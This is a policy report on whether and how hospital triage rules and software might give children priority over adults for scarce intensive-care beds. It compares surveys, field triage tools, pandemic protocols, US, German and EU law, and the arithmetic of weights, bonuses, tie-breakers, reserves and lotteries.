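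Most respondents expected AI to be less biased (82.0%) and more consistent (89%) than people. Most also expected it to miss the nuances of individual cases (73.3%) and to dehumanize health care (61.6%). They ranked accuracy as the most important quality in a decision-maker and empathy as the least important. They were split fairly evenly over whether AI should learn from past human decisions (40.7%) or follow programmed objectives (34.9%). Programmed objectives are safer for a board that wants to control departures, because a system that learns from past decisions may copy an age preference that nobody approved.

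The researchers also randomly assigned respondents to say what a committee should consider or what an AI system should consider, and the two groups gave nearly the same answers. Most people in both groups would give priority to younger patients, and to those with more urgent need or better chances of survival. A board probably doesn't need a separate survey about age just because software will apply the rule.

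Most respondents (87.2%) said that a transplant committee should be able to override the AI, but evidence from emergency departments suggests that this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. The survey also found that 10.5% would be less likely to donate their organs if AI allocated them. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues point out that a fall in donations of about that size would be serious, though nobody knows how many of these people would have donated otherwise. The survey dates from 2022, before ChatGPT, as the researchers note in a blog post, so opinion may well have changed since then.

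### From what people prefer to what a system should do

Suppose a good survey finds that 70% of people would give the bed to the 8-year-old rather than the 68-year-old. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for taking such a result seriously. In a democracy, a health policy needs public support to be legitimate. An unpopular policy may also discourage people from donating organs.

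The argument about donations concerns consequences, so a board could include the effect on donations in its estimate of lives saved. This argument has little force for intensive-care beds, which do not depend on donors. The argument from legitimacy applies to both organs and beds, because the public pays for the service and lives under its rules. But it supports giving the public a say, which involves more than counting first reactions. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues describe their results as relatively intuitive responses rather than considered opinions.

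The main objection is that the same surveys record preferences a hospital should refuse to follow. Moral Machine players tended to spare people of high social status over homeless people. In the kidney study, respondents chose the healthy 70-year-old in 56.1% of comparisons if he rarely drank and in 23.6% if he had drunk heavily. In the 2025 study, 21.2% of respondents thought liver allocation should take account of how much a patient would contribute to society.

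If a board accepts the public's preference for children but rejects its preference for executives, it needs an argument other than majority support for why age is a fair basis for priority and wealth is not. Asking people which attributes are fair does not fully solve the problem. Freedman and colleagues considered only attributes that more people wanted to count than to ignore. Criminal record passed that test by nine answers to four, and they dropped it only because so few people had mentioned it.

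A preference for the young is not necessarily prejudice. Older people in the ventilator study came to share it when they set their own age aside, and the fair innings argument offers a principled reason for it. But some respondents may simply think less of old people. A survey that records only choices cannot separate the two motives, which is another reason to ask people to explain their choices.

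A middle position is to use ethical argument and the law to decide which departures are permissible and how large they may be, and then use surveys to choose within those limits. Suppose a board decides that any age weight for children between 1 and 1.2 is defensible. In the opening case, the child needs a weight above 1.11 (50 ÷ 45) to get the bed. The 68-year-old would therefore get it if the median respondent favoured 1.05, and the child would if the median were 1.15. A median of 7 would be capped at 1.2, and the board should then say that its limit set the weight rather than present 1.2 as the public's choice.

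This seems the best use of surveys, because it gives the public real influence over a question on which reasonable people disagree, without giving them a say in whether to favour executives. But the board sets the limits, and a board that distrusts the public could make them so narrow that consultation changes nothing. Publishing the reasons for the limits before the survey begins would make such narrow limits harder to impose.

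The survey should then measure the weight that the board needs. A researcher could start with both patients at a survival benefit of 45 percentage points and raise the older patient's benefit until the respondent switches to him. Someone who switches at 52 points is in effect choosing a weight of about 1.16 (52 ÷ 45). Respondents should be able to ask for a lottery, and should answer again a week or two later. The sample should include many older people and parents who can speak for young children.

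A board has much less evidence about public attitudes towards identified patients. Participants in the donation experiments were not asked to choose between a patient in the unit and one who is more likely to survive but has not yet arrived. Until researchers study that choice, a board that gives extra weight to the patient who is present can justify it only with the ethical arguments.

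## Checking the rule against emergency protocols and law

A board that has drafted rules on age and named patients should compare them with existing emergency protocols and the law. These protocols and laws differ a good deal. New York's pandemic guidelines put a child ahead of an adult in a tie, while a 2022 German statute barred doctors from considering age at all.

### Field triage for adults and children

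START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment) is a method for sorting casualties at the scene of a disaster, ideally in less than 30 seconds each. A hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed it for adults. In 1995 Lou Romig, an emergency paediatrician in Miami, adapted it for children as JumpSTART. Illinois EMSC's *Pediatric Disaster Triage Training Scenarios* (2016) sets out both methods. Rescuers use JumpSTART for anyone who looks like a child and START for anyone who looks like a young adult.

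Both methods have four categories, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes in its *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*. "Immediate" patients need medical attention within an hour to survive. "Delayed" patients have serious injuries but should stay stable for several hours. "Minor" patients can wait much longer. "Expectant" patients are unlikely to survive, so they get pain relief.

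Rescuers first send everyone who can walk to an area for minor injuries. They then check the remaining casualties in this order, stopping as soon as a result determines the category:

| Check | START | JumpSTART |
|---|---|---|
| No breathing | Open the airway. Immediate if breathing starts, expectant if not | The same, except that a child with a pulse who still isn't breathing gets five breaths before the rescuer decides |
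| Breathing rate | Immediate if above 30 a minute | Immediate if below 15, above 45 or irregular |
| Circulation | Immediate if the wrist has no pulse or colour takes over two seconds to return to pressed skin | Immediate if an uninjured limb has no pulse |
| Mental state | Immediate if the patient cannot follow simple commands, otherwise delayed | Immediate if the child is unresponsive or reacts only aimlessly to pain, otherwise delayed |

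Babies and disabled children who could not walk before the disaster start at the breathing check. Those who show no sign of immediate danger are classed as "delayed" if they have a serious visible injury and "minor" if they don't.

JumpSTART often gives a child a lower priority than START would. In an Illinois EMSC exercise, a teenager breathing 38 times a minute is classed as immediate, although he knows his name and remembers the explosion. A younger child breathing 36 times a minute, who has a pulse and makes eye contact, is classed as delayed. Young children normally breathe faster than adults, so the adult threshold would put many of them in the top category when they could safely wait.

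The five breaths favour children for a physical reason. A child's breathing usually fails before the heart does, so a child who has stopped breathing may still have a pulse, and a few breaths may be enough to restart breathing. If the 15 or so seconds the breaths take are more likely to save a child than an adult, using them on the child follows the survival baseline. The breaths would give children moral priority only if an adult who would benefit as much went without them because of age.

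Illinois EMSC also hopes that a standard procedure will guide decisions that "otherwise may be influenced by emotional issues". JumpSTART is therefore partly meant to stop responders from favouring a child out of distress. It is less clear how well it sorts children. An archived US government page, *JumpSTART Pediatric Triage Algorithm*, describes it as probably the most common tool of its kind in the country but notes that researchers had done little formal review of it.

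### England's tool and the under-twos

One current national tool does give some children higher priority because of their age. In 2023 England introduced a single triage tool for all ages, and NHS England's *NHS Major Incident Triage Tool (MITT)* (2023) sets it out as a flow chart. Clinicians check for catastrophic bleeding, then whether the casualty can walk, is breathing and responds to a voice. They next ask whether the casualty is over 2. Anyone who isn't goes to P1, the top category, which is for patients who need life-saving treatment at once. A one-year-old who is breathing and responsive but not walking therefore gets top priority without any check of breathing rate or pulse. A toddler who can walk goes to P3, the lowest category for survivors, before the age check.

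The tool uses the same thresholds for children over 2 as for adults. They are P1 if they breathe fewer than 12 or more than 23 times a minute, or if their heart rate is 100 or more. Many healthy small children exceed these limits, so the tool tends to put them in P1 as well.

The designers gave clinical reasons for the under-2 step. Trauma records showed that injured children of this age died and needed life-saving treatment more often. They are also hard to assess, especially for crews who rarely treat them, and the designers expected few of them at any one incident. This doesn't look like a departure, because nobody chose to give up expected survival for another value. But it affects the queue in much the same way as a departure would, and it may harm other children. Jenner and Piscitelli (2024), in *Don't forget the children*, warn that babies without serious injuries could fill a children's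 trauma centre and leave it less able to treat older children with life-threatening injuries.

NHS England's *Ten Second Triage tool*, the simpler tool for first responders, has no age step but can still favour babies. Any casualty who is breathing but not talking is P1, including every baby too young to talk.

A hospital should not copy the under-2 step into its software. The step saves a roadside crew from a difficult judgement, but software can apply the normal range for each age instantly. Including the step would not make the software faster, and it would keep an automatic preference for infants. The designers considered a version with age-adjusted thresholds, the Sheffield Paediatric Triage Tool, which predicted children's needs well but was too complex to use at the scene.

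### Switching to crisis rules

Hospitals have more time than ambulance crews, and they normally treat the sickest first. Crisis standards of care are the rules they adopt when they no longer have enough equipment or staff for everyone. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) describes the change as a move away from putting the worst-off first and towards saving the most lives.

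Their model shows a problem with automating the switch. Suppose two patients need one ventilator, which would raise the weaker patient's chance of survival from 20% to 32% and the stronger patient's from 50% to 80%. Under crisis rules, the stronger patient gets it, and the hospital scores the result by the average chance of survival, 50%. Under normal rules, the weaker patient gets it, and the hospital scores the result by the worse-off patient's chance, 32%.

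Suppose the software declares a crisis whenever the score falls below 40%. Normal rules give a score of 32%, which starts a crisis, and crisis rules give 50%, which ends it. Echenique and colleagues avoid this contradiction by shifting the weight on the worst-off gradually and requiring the score used to set the weight to equal the score that results. A hospital can more easily avoid it by having a named official declare the crisis, using measures that the ranking doesn't affect, such as the number of working ventilators in the region.

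### Age in the pandemic protocols

In March 2020 Italy's society for anaesthesia and intensive care, SIAARTI, accepted that hospitals might have to set an age limit for intensive care. The aim was to save resources for patients with "a much greater probability of survival and life expectancy" (quoted by Echenique and colleagues). Counting life expectancy favours younger patients even when older ones are equally likely to survive the emergency. The society's guidance of January 2021, written with specialists in forensic medicine, rejected fixed age limits and treated age as one part of an overall assessment.

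New York's 2015 ventilator guidelines used age only to break ties. The state's Task Force on Life and the Law wanted to save the most lives in an influenza pandemic. Triage officers would group adults by SOFA, the organ-failure score, and draw lots within a group if necessary. The task force rejected old age as a criterion, but if a child and an adult were equally likely to survive, the child could get the ventilator. The task force cited society's strong preference for saving children as one reason.

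The University of Pittsburgh's 2020 model policy, led by Douglas White, ranked patients by points, with fewer points meaning higher priority. A patient got one to four points for organ failure, plus two for a serious chronic disease or four for a disease likely to cause death within a year. Someone with one point for organ failure and two for chronic disease would tie with someone who had three for organ failure alone. Ties went to the patient in the younger life stage, starting with people aged 12 to 40, and a lottery settled any remaining ties.

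Broad groups give these tie-breakers more influence than their name suggests. Suppose one group contains everyone whose survival benefit is between 40 and 60 percentage points. The 8-year-old, with 45, then ties with the 68-year-old, who has 50, and gets priority because of age, which reduces the expected number of lives saved by 0.05. A tie-breaker in this group can reduce that number by up to 0.20, ten times the maximum when ties cover only differences of up to two points. A hospital whose software gives precise estimates should define ties by the difference in benefit rather than use groups designed for a paper form.

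Grouping patients by SOFA score also ranks them by prognosis instead of survival benefit. The two are often similar for ventilators, because most patients who need one would die without it, but they can differ widely for intensive-care beds. A patient whose chance of survival would rise from 85% to 90% with a bed has a better prognosis than either patient in the opening case but would gain only five percentage points.

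### Revisions after complaints

Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah changed their triage plans after disability groups complained to HHS's civil rights office, which then closed the complaints in 2020. Alabama withdrew a ventilator plan that had listed severe intellectual disability as a reason for low priority. Pennsylvania, whose plan resembled the Pittsburgh policy, stopped automatically lowering people's priority for particular disabilities and required individual assessments. Utah stopped considering long-term life expectancy and let patients keep ventilators they had brought from home.

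In England, NICE amended its COVID-19 guideline within days of publishing it. NICE told doctors not to apply a frailty scale to younger people or to people with stable long-term disabilities, whose need for daily help is a poor predictor of whether they would survive an infection.

Most of the complaints concerned disability, but the changes matter for age too. When a plan stops counting long-term survival, younger patients lose their largest advantage. If a board had put the 8-year-old first by counting life-years, a change like Utah's would put the 68-year-old first again. The settlements bind only the states that made them, but hospitals in other states would be unwise to ignore them.

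### American discrimination law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every US hospital. Since 2024 its regulations have included a rule on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. According to National Law Review, HHS's civil rights office first learned of possible bias in such tools through states' crisis standards. The rule applies to non-automated tools as well as AI, as Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains, so it would cover a SOFA chart on paper.

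Under the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital must not discriminate through these tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to find out which of them use inputs that measure age, disability or another protected characteristic, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those.

These duties don't ban age as an input. Whether a use of age is lawful depends largely on the Age Discrimination Act of 1975. Its regulations let a programme use age as a proxy for another characteristic if four conditions are met: age must serve as a measure of that characteristic, the programme must need to measure it, age must be a reasonable way to do so, and measuring it directly for each person must be impractical. Using age to help predict survival could meet these conditions, though the case is weaker if blood tests predict survival just as well. An age weight almost certainly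 fails them, because it favours patients for having lived fewer years and doesn't use age as a proxy for anything else.

HHS's regulations under the same Act presume that special benefits for children are lawful, provided they don't exclude other eligible people from the programme. That presumption would cover child-sized equipment or a children's clinic. Whether it covers a tie-breaker for the last bed is less clear, because the adult who lost the tie would not get the bed. A hospital might argue that both patients were in the programme and had a fair chance under its main rule, but it should get legal advice before relying on that argument.

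Disability law is stricter about the choice of survival measure. A 2024 rule under section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act forbids denying someone care, or giving them less opportunity to receive it, on the basis of a measure that discounts extra years of life because of disability. Several states have challenged parts of the rule in court. QALYs can discount years in this way, for example by counting 20 years with a lasting disability as 14 healthy ones. A US hospital that wants to count years should therefore do so without quality weights, though it would still face the objection to using long-term survival as a criterion.

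The rule on decision support tools, 45 CFR 92.210, remains in force after a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulations in *Tennessee v. Kennedy* in October 2025. HHS (2026) announced in June that the ruling concerned gender identity and that the core protections remained in effect. The accompanying Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the other provisions still apply.

### Germany's triage statute

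In December 2021, in a case brought by people with severe disabilities, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care is scarce. Dederer (2021), in *Keine Triage ohne gesetzliche Grundlage*, notes that the court expressly required protection only for disabled people, but argues that its reasoning called for a general law on triage in a pandemic.

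Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act, which Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarizes. When a communicable disease had at least partly caused a shortage, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival. They could not count age, disability or frailty, so a children-first tie-breaker would have been unlawful. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree, so a hospital could not have left the decision to software. In the opening case, they would have chosen the 68-year-old, who had an 80% chance of survival with the bed, compared with 75% for the child.

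Section 5c also banned withdrawing intensive care from one patient to give it to another. Such a ban can lead to more deaths than a modest age weight. Suppose a patient now in a bed has a 10% chance of survival with continued treatment and none without it, while the same bed would raise a new patient's chance from 10% to 70%. Giving the bed to the new patient would save an expected 0.5 lives on balance (0.60 − 0.10), but the ban prevents this. It also strongly favours whoever arrived first. In the rescue case from the start of this report, the failing child could have kept her bed for the last treatment, however much that harmed the patients turned away.

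Under New York's guidelines, by contrast, triage officers would reassess each patient after 48 and 120 hours and could reassign the ventilator of someone who was not improving. This saves more lives and makes doctors more willing to try treatment when a patient's prognosis is uncertain, since they can end it later. But patients with disabilities may reasonably fear a hospital that can stop treatment while it is still helping them.

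Fourteen doctors, backed by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged section 5c as an intrusion on their professional freedom. The Constitutional Court declared the section void by six votes to two in September 2025 and published the decision that November. It ruled that the federal parliament had no power to regulate the matter, which belongs to the states. It did not decide whether the ban on withdrawal or the exclusion of age was acceptable in substance.

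Germany has not yet replaced the statute. In June 2026 the health ministers of the German states agreed, with no votes against, that Germany needs a law that protects disabled people and gives doctors legal certainty. They commissioned a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or only the federal parliament can (Gesundheitsministerkonferenz, 2026). Until a law passes, hospitals have no triage statute to follow, although the 2021 ruling still obliges lawmakers to act. Doctors who move a ventilator also risk prosecution, since the German Ethics Council concluded in 2020 that ending one patient's treatment to save another was not lawful.

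The German Disability Council wants the new law to be stricter than the old one. In its April 2026 paper, *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, the council asks lawmakers to keep the ban on withdrawal and to rule out age, remaining lifespan and quality of life as criteria. It also wants hospitals not to compare survival chances among patients who each have a real prospect of surviving treatment. Hospitals would then have to choose by lottery or order of arrival. In the opening case, a lottery would save on average only 0.025 fewer lives than choosing the patient who would gain more. If one patient would gain 60 points and the other 10, it would save 0.25 fewer, which seems a large loss to accept in order to avoid biased predictions that a hospital could test and correct.

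### The 2017 rule on driverless cars

German officials had already rejected the preference for the young that most Moral Machine players showed. In 2017 a government ethics commission on automated driving, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, wrote that when an accident is unavoidable, software must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. In 2021 parliament added a similar ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics to the Road Traffic Act.

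The commission's rule is a weaker precedent for triage than it looks, because a car that swerves towards an older pedestrian kills someone who might otherwise have been safe, while a hospital that gives the bed to a child fails to rescue an older patient already in danger. Still, section 5c took much the same approach to hospitals, so a board in Germany can expect resistance to any age weight.

### The EU AI Act

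The EU's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk, under essential services in Annex III. Developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, and hospitals that use the systems have duties too. The Act has no rule on whether a child should come before an adult, so a hospital could comply with it and still break national discrimination law.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, National Law Review reports. They will now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Triage software can fall into both groups, so a hospital buying it now should plan for the earlier date.

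### What a board could keep

An age weight that applies in every decision has the least support, since none of these protocols contains one. A tie-breaker for children has a direct precedent in New York, but its legality under US law is uncertain. In Germany, it would have been illegal in a pandemic while section 5c was in force.

None of the protocols tells staff to favour a patient because of a name or a campaign. The New York and Pittsburgh plans also assign the decision to a triage officer instead of the patient's own doctor, which makes personal appeals less effective. US discrimination law doesn't directly forbid favouring a famous patient, because fame is not a protected characteristic. But if exceptions went mostly to white or non-disabled patients, the hospital could face a discrimination complaint.

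| Regime | Use of age | Use of identity or publicity | Withdrawing treatment from one patient for another | Could a child win a tie because of age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START and JumpSTART | Determines which checks to use | None | Not covered | No |
| England's MITT | Under-2s who reach the age step go to P1 | None | Not covered | Only through the under-2 step |
| Italy, March 2020 | Possible upper age limit | None | Allowed if treatment is failing | Not covered, but life expectancy favours the young |
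| New York, 2015 | Tie-breaker for children | None | Allowed after reassessment | Yes |
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | Tie-breaker by life stage | None | Allowed after reassessment | Yes, from age 12, as part of the youngest group |
| US federal law, late 2026 | Allowed as a necessary stand-in for something else | Not directly covered | No general ban | Uncertain |
| Germany's section 5c, now void | Forbidden | None, because only survival counted | Forbidden | No |
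| Germany, late 2026 | No triage statute | No triage statute | No triage statute, but a risk of prosecution | Uncertain |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Left to other law | Left to other law | Left to other law | Left to other law |

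## Writing a departure as a rule

A board that has decided to give children some priority still has to tell the software how much, and in what form. There are six main forms, and two that rank one pair of patients the same way may rank another pair differently.

A harder version of the opening case shows how they differ. Suppose the bed would raise the 8-year-old's chance of survival from 10% to 55%, and the 68-year-old's from 20% to 75%. The girl's survival benefit is 0.45 and the man's is 0.55, so he gets the bed under the survival baseline. Choosing her instead would save 0.10 fewer expected lives, or about one extra death for every ten such choices.

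### Tie-breakers, weights and points

Let c be the child's survival benefit and a the adult's. The three simplest rules give the child the bed in these conditions:

- Tie-breaker with a tolerance band t: a − c ≤ t
- Age weight w: w × c > a
- Bonus of k points: c + k > a

To get the bed, the 8-year-old therefore needs a band of at least 0.10, a weight above about 1.22 (0.55 ÷ 0.45), or a bonus above 0.10. With a band of 0.02, the 68-year-old gets it. A weight of 1.3 raises the 8-year-old's score to 0.585, and a bonus of 0.12 raises it to 0.57, so she gets the bed under either.

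The weight and the bonus can favor different patients when both have little to gain. Suppose a child would gain 0.05 and an adult 0.16. A bonus of 0.12 raises the child's score to 0.17, so she gets the bed although the adult would gain more than three times as much. A weight of 1.3 raises her score only to 0.065, so the adult gets it. A bonus can even give a bed to a child whom treatment would harm. If her predicted benefit is −0.02, the same bonus raises her score to 0.10, ahead of an adult who would gain 0.08. A board that prefers points should therefore require a minimum predicted benefit before awarding any.

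A weight sacrifices more benefit when both patients have a lot to gain. If a child would gain 0.70 and an adult 0.90, a weight of 1.3 raises the child's score to 0.91, so she gets the bed and 0.20 of benefit is lost. The bonus would raise her score only to 0.82, so the adult would get the bed. With a bonus, the loss in one decision can't exceed the bonus itself, but with a weight the maximum loss grows with the child's benefit. Combining a weight with a limit on the benefit lost in each decision avoids both problems.

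Between one child and one adult, a tie-breaker that favours the child has the same effect as a bonus. If a is the adult's gain, c is the child's gain and t is the width of the tie band, then a − c ≤ t is the same condition as c + t ≥ a. A band of 0.12 would therefore also give the bed to the child who gains 0.05.

Tie-breakers can produce a circular ranking when three or more patients compete. Suppose that ties go to the younger patient, that the band is 0.07, and that a 40-year-old with a benefit of 0.51 joins the other two. The child ties with the 40-year-old and wins on age, as the 40-year-old does against the 68-year-old. But the 68-year-old beats the child outright, because the 68-year-old's benefit is 0.10 greater. A program that compares patients in pairs may then give the bed to whichever of them it compared last. The solution is to find the patient with the greatest benefit, collect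 everyone within 0.07 of that patient, and choose the youngest. Here the 40-year-old gets the bed, with a benefit 0.04 below the greatest available.

An age weight has to multiply survival benefit. If a programmer applied the 1.3 to survival with the bed instead, the child would score 0.715 (1.3 × 0.55) against the older patient's 0.75, and he would get the bed. Weights also compound, so a hospital that gave the child 1.3 for age and 1.2 for severity would give her a combined weight of 1.56, which perhaps nobody intended.

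### Reserves, lotteries and caps

A reserve sets aside some beds for children. If the free bed is a reserved one, the 8-year-old gets it, and otherwise the 68-year-old does. The benefit lost depends on who needs a bed that day. When the reserve displaces the 68-year-old in favor of the 8-year-old, the loss is 0.10. If no child needs the bed and it stays empty while he goes without, the loss is his whole benefit, 0.55. A reserve should therefore release its unused beds to adults after a stated time.

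The effect of a rule reserving "one bed in three for children" also depends on whether staff fill the reserved bed first or last, which that wording doesn't specify. Suppose there are three beds, one of them reserved, with two children who would gain 0.60 and 0.30 and three adults who would gain 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. If staff fill the reserved bed first, the child with 0.60 takes it and the adults with 0.55 and 0.50 take the others. The survival baseline would have chosen the same three patients, so the reserve changes nothing. If staff fill the reserved bed last, the child with 0.60 and the adult with 0.55 take the ordinary beds, and the child with 0.30 gets the reserved one ahead of the adult with 0.50, which lowers the total gain by 0.20.

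If a lottery with unequal chances gives the child the bed with probability q, the expected loss of benefit is q × (a − c). At 60%, that is 0.06 in this case. But a fixed chance does not depend on how much each patient would gain. Between a child who would gain 0.01 and an adult who would gain 0.60, the same 60% chance gives an expected loss of 0.35. The hospital could instead make each patient's chance proportional to their weighted benefit. With a weight of 1.3, the 8-year-old's chance would be about 52% (0.585 ÷ 1.135), and the child who would gain 0.01 would have a chance of about 2%. Staff who dislike the result of a lottery can also find a reason to draw again, so the software should draw once and record the result before anyone sees it.

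A cap on the total expected lives lost through departures only limits another rule, which must still choose between patients. If the board allows a loss of one expected life a year, an age weight of 1.3 can favour ten children like the 8-year-old, but the eleventh gets no extra priority. Two identical children may then get different answers because one fell ill in March and the other in November, which is hard to defend to the second family. It seems better to cap the expected loss from each decision and use the annual total to prompt the board to review the rule. Both the loss per decision and the annual total come from the model's own predictions, so a model that overestimates how much children benefit will also underestimate the loss.

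| Form and setting | Who gets the bed | Expected price here | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie-breaker, band of 0.02 | The 68-year-old | 0 | A wide band works like a large bonus |
| Age weight of 1.3 | The 8-year-old | 0.10 | Costly when both benefits are high |
| Bonus of 0.12 | The 8-year-old | 0.10 | Favours children who would gain very little |
| Reserve | The 8-year-old, if the bed is reserved | 0.10, or 0 if unreserved | Empty beds, or no effect at all |
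| Lottery, 60% for the child | Either | 0.06 | Ignores large differences, if the chance is fixed |
| Age weight of 1.3, total cap of one life | The 8-year-old, ten times | 0.10 each time | Later patients lose out |

### Points for children in US lung allocation

The United States has given children explicit points in lung allocation since 9 March 2023, when a single score replaced a system of ranked groups. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN, 2021) listed better access for children among the aims when it proposed the score. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and those that took effect on 7 May 2026.

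| Part of the score | Most points, 2023 | Most points, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Predicted survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height that make a match harder | 15 | 14.17 |
| Under 18 at registration | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

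The children's bonus is very large. Let W be the number of days in the next year that a patient can expect to live without a transplant. The formula for urgency is now

urgency points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − W/365) − 1) ÷ 24.

A patient who can expect to live 210 days without a transplant gets only about 3 points, and one who can expect 24 days gets about as many as a child gets for age alone. Predicted survival after a transplant makes even less difference between most patients. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues found in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that just over half of adults on the list at the end of 2024 had between 1,360 and 1,485 predicted days out of a possible 1,826, a range worth about 1.6 points. About two-thirds of the adults who received lungs that year had total scores below 36, so the 20 points that a child then received were more than half the total score of most adult recipients.

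The total harm to adults is still probably small, because so few children need lungs. Of 3,404 lung transplants in 2024, 29 went to children. Even if each child displaced an adult, that would be 29 adults in a year, and some of them would have received other lungs soon afterwards. A hospital whose intensive-care unit treats many children could not expect the same result from a similar bonus.

*Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) compared the years before and after the change. Children received the first offer for 11% of available lungs, up from 4%. Transplants of adult lungs into children rose from 5 to 20, but transplants from child donors into children fell from 17 to 6, so the total rose only from 22 to 26. Deaths and removals for being too sick fell from 30 to 22 per 100 patient-years among children under 12 and rose from 14 to 20 among those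 aged 12 to 17. Neither change means much, because each group had only about 30 patients and the range of uncertainty around the rate of 20 runs from 0.5 to 109. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* also describes children's mortality on the waiting list as similar before and after.

Across all ages, there were 16% more transplants per patient-year and 29% fewer deaths and removals in the same comparison. These results are encouraging, but the new score also changed other things, including how far lungs could travel, so we can't tell from them how much adults lost because of the children's points. OPTN's list of possible measures for the latest version includes deaths and transplants by age group, but no estimate of adult survival lost because of the bonus. A hospital could estimate this loss by rerunning the ranking without the bonus and comparing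 predicted survival.

The 2026 change shows how a bonus can lose value without anyone deciding that children matter less. Federal officials had found that organizations were increasingly offering lungs out of the official order. In November 2025 the network's board used an emergency power to give nearby patients more points, hoping that a simpler process would improve compliance. It cut every other part of the score in proportion, so a child's advantage over a sicker adult did not change, but her advantage over an adult closer to the donor shrank. Suppose a child is 1,000 nautical miles from the donor and an otherwise identical adult is in the donor's hospital. The child led by about 17.2 points under the 2023 formulas and now leads by about 7.6. At 360 miles, the median distance for children in the first year, the lead fell only from about 18.5 to 16.7.

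The network's lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, an advocacy group. The change will expire after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently after public comment.

The bonus also has a sharp cutoff at 18. A patient registered the day before turning 18 gets 18.89 points for as long as the wait lasts, and one registered two days later gets none. In a May 2026 comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works for one of the network's member institutions, said that this creates a perverse incentive in listing. He proposed points that taper off until about age 21. He also suggested cutting the maximum to 15, and argued that no adult, however ill, could overcome even that. This is an exaggeration, since urgency alone can earn an adult 23.61 points. But the taper seems sensible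 for a bonus this large. The cutoff would matter much less with a weight of 1.1 or a narrow tie-breaker.

### NICE's severity weights

England's NICE offers a precedent for weights, though it uses them to decide which drugs to fund. Since 2022 it has multiplied the QALYs a drug provides by 1, 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how severe the disease is. NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024) explains that severity is measured by absolute shortfall, the number of future QALYs patients lose to the disease under existing treatment, and proportional shortfall, the share they lose.

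| Weight | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 12 QALYs | Below 85% |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 85% to 95% |
| 1.7 | 18 QALYs or more | 95% or more |

The drug gets the higher of the two weights, 1.7. NICE raised its standard limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY from April 2026, so this weight can justify paying up to £59,500 per unweighted QALY.

These weights do not mention age, but they can work as age weights. Suppose a healthy 8-year-old could expect 25 more QALYs and a healthy 68-year-old 10, after discounting future years. If a disease takes three-quarters of each total, the child loses 18.75 QALYs and her drug gets a weight of 1.7. The older patient loses 7.5, so his drug gets a weight of 1. He could never qualify for a higher weight by absolute shortfall, because he has fewer than 12 QALYs to lose. The review confirms that age is strongly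 related to absolute shortfall. A board that adopts a severity weight should check whether the weight also favours younger patients.

NICE wanted other patients to lose no more under the new weights than under the old system, which gave extra weight to treatments at the end of life. It called this opportunity cost neutrality and checked it by comparing average weights. The mean weight was 1.125 over 91 decisions up to July 2024, compared with 1.122 over 464 decisions under the old system. Other patients still lose something compared with having no weights at all.

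The result also depends on whether NICE counts appraisals or decisions, since one appraisal can contain several decisions, for instance about different groups of patients. When each appraisal is counted once, the mean weight fell from 1.157 to 1.102, which supports the drug industry's complaint that the new system is less generous. NICE had designed the weights using decisions and reasonably kept to that unit, but neither method accounts for how many patients a decision affects. A weight of 1.7 has the same effect on the average whether it applies to a common cancer or to a disease with 50 patients.

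In September 2024 NICE said it would investigate if the cumulative mean fell below 1.10 for two consecutive quarters. The mean had already been below that level in two separate quarters of 2023, at 1.096 and 1.098. A trigger like this takes little work to apply and makes a vague promise to monitor specific. But the results are noisy, and NICE estimated that it would need more than 400 decisions to detect a difference of 0.05. The trigger also sets only a lower limit, which would catch weights that had become less generous, whereas a hospital worried about lives lost to a departure needs an upper limit.

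A hospital could not use the average weight for this purpose. Doubling every weight would let more drugs through at NICE, which compares each drug with a fixed limit, but it would not change how an intensive-care unit ranks patients for a fixed number of beds. The hospital can still borrow the running total and the trigger, and apply them to the losses its departures cause.

NICE chose the sizes of its weights pragmatically, without good evidence of how much extra weight the public would give to severe disease. It says in *Questions from the public* (2026) that it has helped to commission a larger survey that could inform the weights. NICE also says that participants in an earlier public dialogue changed their views significantly when they learned that money for new treatments displaces other care. Some were surprised that NICE does not know which patients lose out. A hospital has an advantage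 here, because it can often name the patient who would otherwise have had the bed.

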